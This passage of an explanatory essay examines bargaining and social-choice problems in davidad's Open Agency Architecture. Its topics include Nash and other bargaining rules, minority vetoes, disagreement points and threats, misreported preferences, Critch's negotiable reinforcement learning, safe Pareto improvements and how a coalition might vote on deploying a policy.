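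The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that a group may have good reason to choose by lottery, because a coin toss can be fairer than handing a prize to one person. That defence is weaker for a coalition that draws a top-level policy once and may then live with it for decades. In the example, the lottery scores only slightly higher than B, with a Nash product of 35.27 against 35. North and South could sensibly deploy B and avoid a 13% chance that South ends up with 2.

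Some stakeholders may not care about expected utility. A health ministry, for example, might judge a policy by the number of deaths in the worst 5% of cases. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) notes that combining preferences of this kind can again make one stakeholder a dictator, much as in Arrow's theorem.

### Combining specifications instead of choosing a policy

A coalition could avoid using utilities by agreeing on the specification itself. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests this for the decision to authorise an AI system. Stakeholders would vote to choose a small set of measures, using methods designed to elect a committee that represents different groups, and then set a threshold for each measure with a procedure based on the median.

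If three states propose to cap the risk of a laboratory escape at 1%, 2% and 10%, the median is 2%. If the third state raises its proposal to 50%, the median stays at 2%, but the average rises from about 4% to almost 18%. The procedure requires no utilities or disagreement point, and it produces a public standard that a proof checker can apply.

But separate medians can add up to a standard that no policy can meet. Suppose the states set three limits, and that any two of the strict limits are achievable together but not all three:

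| | Escape risk | Research halted | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1% | 10% | £5 billion |
| State 2 | 5% | 10% | £1 billion |
| State 3 | 1% | 40% | £1 billion |
| Median | 1% | 10% | £1 billion |

Every state made a workable proposal, but the medians combine the strictest part of each. Bachmann and colleagues describe the joint choice of measures and thresholds as an open problem. Bargaining over policies avoids agreement on a specification the system can't meet, because the system can carry out every policy under consideration. It also settles more, since many policies may satisfy the same specification and stakeholders may care a great deal about which one the system follows. However, a shared specification is much easier for outsiders to read and challenge than a point on a frontier.

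### ARIA's research on the question

In January 2024, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig told a mailing list for social-choice researchers about ARIA's new programme and said that davidad had personally expressed an interest in working with them (Heitzig, 2024, *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*). That October, ARIA called for proposals, offering £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work on the programme's social side. The topics included "quantitative bargaining solutions" for "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". ARIA suggested combining specifications of what a system should reach and avoid into one function that scores trajectories. It also suggested exploring the Pareto frontier with reinforcement learning and finding a policy that implements the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps.

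Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads one of the six teams that ARIA funded. The team studies how to aggregate safety preferences for AI systems. Its members include Heitzig and Wesley Holliday, who had both written with Conitzer, and Paul Goldberg, who co-wrote the work on lotteries acceptable to everyone. So far, the team's results concern vetoes and minimum standards more than Nash's rule or its alternatives.

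Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options should be considered at all in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* They would exclude an option if too few people approve of it, if it disproportionately harms a minority, or if a decisively better option exists. To protect minorities, they let a group S of the n voters block an option if all members of S disapprove of it and all prefer more than a fraction 1 − |S|/n of the options to it. Suppose ten voters judge five policies. Three voters who disapprove of a policy and rank it last can block it, because they prefer 80% of the options to it and need more than 70%. Two such voters can't, because they need more than 80%.

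This rule can let through options that hardly anyone likes if the opponents disagree about what is worse. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that divides the group's size by the number of people who approve of the option. Two opponents facing eight supporters then need to prefer more than 75% of the options, so they succeed. Under this version, no option passes without the approval of at least half the voters.

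The researchers tested the rules on five datasets. One contained people's judgments of AI answers to 319 ethical prompts, and another contained 60 cases from a survey on priorities for kidney transplants. A plain majority threshold passed options that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 prompts and 37 of the 60 transplant cases. The first veto rule passed options that lacked majority approval in 52 of the prompts and all 60 transplant cases. The preferred version never passed either kind of option in any dataset. All this assumes that voters answer truthfully.

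In the OAA, such a test could remove policies before the solver starts. Nash's rule suits this arrangement because removing policies it would not have used does not change its choice. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a veto against C would also reduce South's share.

Two other papers cover the case where every option falls below someone's minimum. In one of their examples, a cautious chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests, while a permissive one gives harmful replies to 0.9% and refuses 3%. A regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%, which requires sending at least 75% of conversations to the cautious version. A customer caps refusals at 10%, which allows at most 58%, so no split satisfies both.

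Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, look for the lottery that the fewest stakeholders reject. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in general. Counting rejections also ignores their severity. The customer's rejection counts the same whether the cautious version has a 75% share, with 12% refusals, or a 100% share, with 15% refusals.

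Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, measure severity instead, and the problem of units returns. If a stakeholder multiplies its utilities and its minimum by ten, its answers stay the same but its shortfall grows tenfold. They therefore divide each shortfall by a measure of how widely the stakeholder's utilities vary across the options:

vᵢ(x) = max{0, τᵢ − Uᵢ(x)} / ‖uᵢ − ūᵢ‖,

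where τᵢ is the minimum, ūᵢ is the stakeholder's average utility, and the double bars denote the length of the list of differences. The method then minimises ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). With p = 1 this is the average violation, in the spirit of the utilitarian rule. As p grows, the largest violation dominates, as under the egalitarian rule. In a simulation, moving from one extreme to the other cut the largest violation from 0.391 to 0.225 and raised the average from 0.047 to 0.066.

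The scaling removes the arbitrary units, but it is still a convention, and two stakeholders with equal scores may suffer very different harms. Teh and Goldberg warn that any safety requirement that must hold without exception should be a constraint on the menu of policies rather than a term in the sum. davidad's plan follows the same order, with the safety limits proved before the stakeholders bargain.

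The example of North and South suggests why Ammann, in a May 2026 thesis, asks for bargaining solutions that can handle uncertain preferences. If the elicitor can establish only that policy B is worth between 4.5 and 5.5 to South, the probability of A under Nash's rule could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%.

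## Deciding who bargains, with what power, and whether to deploy

The solver can divide the gains between North and South only after someone has fixed the list of stakeholders, their weights and what each gets without a deal. Kolly and Segerie objected in April 2023 that these choices could be politically very hard. The stakeholders might be countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations or people not yet born, and someone would also have to decide how to represent them and how to measure what each gains or loses in every scenario. Kolly and Segerie hoped that most participants would put humanity's survival first and that the search for loopholes would expose harmful desiderata, but they doubted that anyone could rely on this.

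### Who gets a seat

davidad conceded that a coalition must settle separately who gets bargaining power. The citizens' assemblies or elected representatives he suggested could make the choice more legitimate. But an assembly of North's citizens would still have to turn its members' views into one set of utilities, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. In October 2024 ARIA's call for proposals still listed representative input among its open problems.

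The number of seats and the weights turn out to be the same question. With weights, Nash's rule maximises

(U_N − d_N)^(w_N) × (U_S − d_S)^(w_S),

where N stands for North, S for South, and d for the disagreement point. Doubling North's weight moves the result from (7.67, 4.60) to about (10.22, 3.07) and raises the probability of policy A from 13% to 64%. North can get exactly the same result with no extra weight by entering the talks as two states with identical preferences, because its gain then appears twice in the product. A federation would do better to send its members separately.

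Even a stakeholder with a tiny weight has a veto, since the rule never picks an option that leaves anyone below the disagreement point. Being excluded is therefore far worse than having a low weight. People excluded from the bargaining count only if some stakeholder cares about them or the shared safety limits cover them.

Future people are the hardest case. An advocate could represent them, but would have to guess what they will want. It is also unclear what disagreement point to give people whose existence depends on which policy is chosen.

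### Fallbacks and threats

davidad does not specify a disagreement point. In davidad's original post, stakeholders receive a report on how the world would develop without the policy, but only after the solver has made its choice. He comes closest in an earlier post, *Threat Model*, which defines a good AI strategy as "a strong Pareto improvement" over the default strategies, for a coalition amounting to roughly a weighted majority of the important AI decision-makers. This suggests that the fallback is whatever the parties would do otherwise, which may well be a race.

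Suppose North thinks it has a one-in-three chance of winning such a race and getting an outcome worth 12, and expects 0 if it loses. Its fallback is then 4 instead of 0, and Nash's rule gives about (9.67, 3.40). davidad's case for a coalition depends on leaders believing that even the winner of a race might not survive it. But the more dangerous North thinks a race would be, the lower its fallback and the smaller its share. A state therefore gets a larger share if it thinks a race is safe, or pretends to think so.

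North can also gain by making a threat. If it announces that it will impose sanctions if talks fail, and these would lower its own utility by 1 and South's by 3, the disagreement point becomes (−1, −3) and the result is again (9.67, 3.40). On this stretch of the frontier, a threat benefits North whenever it would lower South's utility by more than 0.6 for each unit it lowers North's. If South believes the threat and accepts the bargain, North never has to impose the sanctions.

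Nash extended his bargaining theory in 1953 to players who choose their threats before they bargain. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes a similar arrangement in which each player picks a fallback strategy, and the result of playing the two strategies against each other is the disagreement point. Diffractor looks for less harmful disagreement points that would make threats matter less, but treats the problem as open.

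A coalition could instead commission an independent forecast of the status quo to use as the disagreement point, which would make bluffing harder. But a state could still improve its position by changing the underlying facts, for instance by expanding its AI programme before the talks, and that is the behaviour the coalition is supposed to prevent.

### False reports

Stakeholders can also lie about their preferences. If South claims that policy A is worth 0 to it instead of 2, the solver picks B with certainty. South's true utility rises from 4.6 to 5, while North's falls from 7.67 to 7. A bigger lie can backfire. If South also claims that B is worth only 1, the solver drops B and picks A with 40% probability and C with 60%. South's true utility is then 4.4 and North's is 6, so both do worse than if South had told the truth.

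*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Critch, lists six open problems in order of estimated difficulty, with honest reporting fifth. A party may exaggerate its fallback to extract concessions, or misstate its beliefs so that the machine's decisions seem to affect it more. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related limit for a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them. When neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever both could gain.

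Formal specifications help a little, because other stakeholders can read South's desiderata and compare them with its laws and spending. But South's claims about how much it minds an outcome are much harder to refute than its claims about viruses.

### When stakeholders believe different things

Honest stakeholders may still disagree about the facts, as North and South do about where the next outbreak will start. Critch's paper shows what an efficient agreement between such parties looks like. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy. Critch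 proves that a robot cannot follow this policy by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities.

In the general result, after observations o, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the initial weights, Pⱼ(o) is the probability that party j gave to those observations, given the machine's actions, and Eⱼ is the expected value under party j's own beliefs. A party whose predictions fail loses weight. These weights multiply terms in a sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and are not the exponents in Nash's product. Every Pareto-optimal policy fits this formula for some pair of initial weights, so a bargaining solution only has to choose among them.

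Suppose North thinks each outbreak has an 80% chance of coming from a laboratory, South thinks the chance is 20%, and both treat outbreaks as independent. If they start with equal weights, one laboratory outbreak shifts the ratio of their weights to 4:1 in North's favour, and a second shifts it to 16:1.

It is doubtful that South would still accept this. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that making such bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties stay willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. South agreed because it expected to win. After two laboratory outbreaks, its interests count for one seventeenth of the total, but its people may be as exposed to farm viruses as before. Its government, or the next one, would have a strong reason to leave. The OAA's time limits give it an opportunity, because South can demand new weights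 when the policy expires. But if North foresees this, the bet is worth less to North from the start.

The bet also produces less total utility than an even split, 30 rather than 40, whatever colour the robot sees. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because they disagree, and their confident predictions cannot both be right. Such bets may be acceptable over cake, but there is a good case for forbidding them over protection from pandemics. The guaranteed minimum that davidad hoped to include would at least limit how much a stakeholder could lose.

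Critch's result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have nothing left to learn from each other. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, she should want it and might give up some weight to get it. Critch and Russell add that real owners remain active in the world after they build the machine, so a state in the coalition that gains influence from laboratory outbreaks has less reason to prevent them. The formula also does not determine how much weight a stakeholder with a credal set should lose, because the distributions in the set give a range of probabilities for the same event.

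### Disagreement about what is fair

North and South would also disagree about which bargaining solution to use. North does best under the utilitarian rule, then Kalai–Smorodinsky, then Nash, then the egalitarian rule, and South's order is the reverse. They could choose a rule before the elicitors produce any utilities, but each state would probably guess which rule favours it.

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work together when their owners' interests partly conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when nobody settles in advance which fairness rule the systems should follow. In its example game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B they get (4, 1), if both choose S they get (2, 2), and otherwise they get nothing. The utilitarian rule favours B, and the egalitarian rule favours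 S. A shared coin toss between the two, worth (3, 1.5) on average, maximises the Nash product. If one owner trains a utilitarian agent and the other an egalitarian one, the agents may choose differently and both get nothing, even though each follows a reasonable idea of fairness.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared an idea of fairness and much worse when they did not. In one of these games, some agents mistook their partner's fairness rule for cheating and punished the partner.

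The researchers then built agents that could switch between several fairness rules. In the game with B and S, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists of acceptable rules had nothing in common. The drawback is that an agent that accepts either of two rules ends up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. The researchers also gave both agents the same correct model of their environment and left disagreements between world-models, which the OAA explicitly allows, for later work.

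Safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the damage without settling what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, made it the subject of a 2026 research agenda. In one of the agenda's examples, party A demands 50% of the influence over a future AI's values. Party B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Both could keep their demands but agree to fight for control without the device if the demands clash. The outcome would still be bad, but it would be better for both than if B triggered the device, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of a fair share.

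North and South could do something similar by promising to respect basic safety limits even if the talks fail, while the solver still uses the harsher disagreement point to calculate their shares. But a party may demand more if failure would be less harmful, so each needs evidence that the promise hasn't changed the other's demands. The parties may also prefer different improvements, which creates a new bargaining problem. A hasty commitment by an early AI system could also rule out such agreements.

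### One solver or many negotiators

Instead of using the OAA's single solver, each stakeholder could have its own AI system and let the systems bargain. Stakeholders then wouldn't have to agree on a rule, weights or software, and each would keep control of its own system. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could increase people's capacity to act enough for them to escape zero-sum traps in politics. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient arrangement whoever holds the legal rights at the start. AI negotiators could make bargaining much cheaper. But the initial rights still determine who has to pay whom, so the argument leaves open who should hold them, which is much the same question as where to set the disagreement point.

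Separate systems can also fail in a way that a single solver cannot. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before either notices that the demands are incompatible. A single solver calculates all the shares together, so they are always compatible. But a mistake in its rule or software affects everyone, and stakeholders can still make threats before they submit their figures. For decisions where a single failure could be irreversible, the single solver still looks better, if the parties can agree to use it. Separate negotiators make more sense for ordinary disputes that people can reopen.

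### The vote on deployment

After stakeholders read the reports, davidad would have them decide on deployment by a weighted majority vote, "or something that a weighted majority prefers to majority vote". The vote gives them a chance to catch errors in the specifications or the world-model. It also gives the majority a second source of power, in addition to its weight in the bargain.

Suppose North holds 60% of the votes. davidad's description seems to put the random draw before the review, so North could reject policy B whenever it is drawn and ask for another draw until A comes up. This would turn A's 13% chance into a near certainty. The coalition can prevent this by voting on the lottery before drawing, and by agreeing that a rejection does not automatically lead to a new draw.

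The bargain gives an outvoted minority some protection, because no stakeholder ends up below its disagreement point, judged by its own figures. This protection is weak if a threat has lowered that point. When North threatens sanctions, for example, any policy worth more than −3 counts as a gain for South. A minority may also learn something from the reports that makes it regret its figures, and then only the safety limits and the time limit on deployment protect it.

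A coalition could add a supermajority requirement or a group veto like the one Dong and colleagues designed. Unanimity would protect minorities best, but every member could then hold out for concessions, and a member content with the status quo could block everything. davidad's wording permits any of these safeguards, but it leaves the choice to the majority they are supposed to restrain. States outside the coalition have no vote, and the standard in *Threat Model* does not require that they be better off.

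### Whether anyone would pay the cost

All this assumes that powerful states and laboratories would join. Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major laboratories would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, possibly longer if the simulations needed a lot of computing power. They also thought the plan would work only with systems very close to general human ability, which is when laboratories would give up the most by stopping. In a later review, one of them wrote that politicians would not yet seriously consider a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. Another commenter doubted that the politics would work even if all the technical parts did.

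davidad's main reply is his coalition argument, that a bargain can leave everyone better off than a race. In *Threat Model* he was optimistic about such negotiations and thought that any strategy without this property would need "unrealistic governance victories". He also expected different laboratories to be good at different parts of the OAA. They could therefore contribute components, as countries do to the International Space Station, and no single laboratory would have to build the whole thing. Early versions might help them divide money and computing power for the research itself, which would let the parties try the procedure on smaller decisions.

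The roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's annex called for commitments from laboratories in late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest, followed by an international consortium by 2029. The coalition argument gives a reason why everyone might prefer a bargain to a race, but it doesn't settle who would stop first. A laboratory that pauses for a year is immediately at a disadvantage, and it may gain nothing if a major rival keeps going.

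Rivals do cooperate when they have to give up less. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), to which davidad contributed, sets out research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The paper argues that competing developers have a common interest in sharing some work on risk evaluation, standards and verification, much as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. Such work gives away little competitive advantage, whereas the OAA would require its members to share control of the most powerful system they could build.
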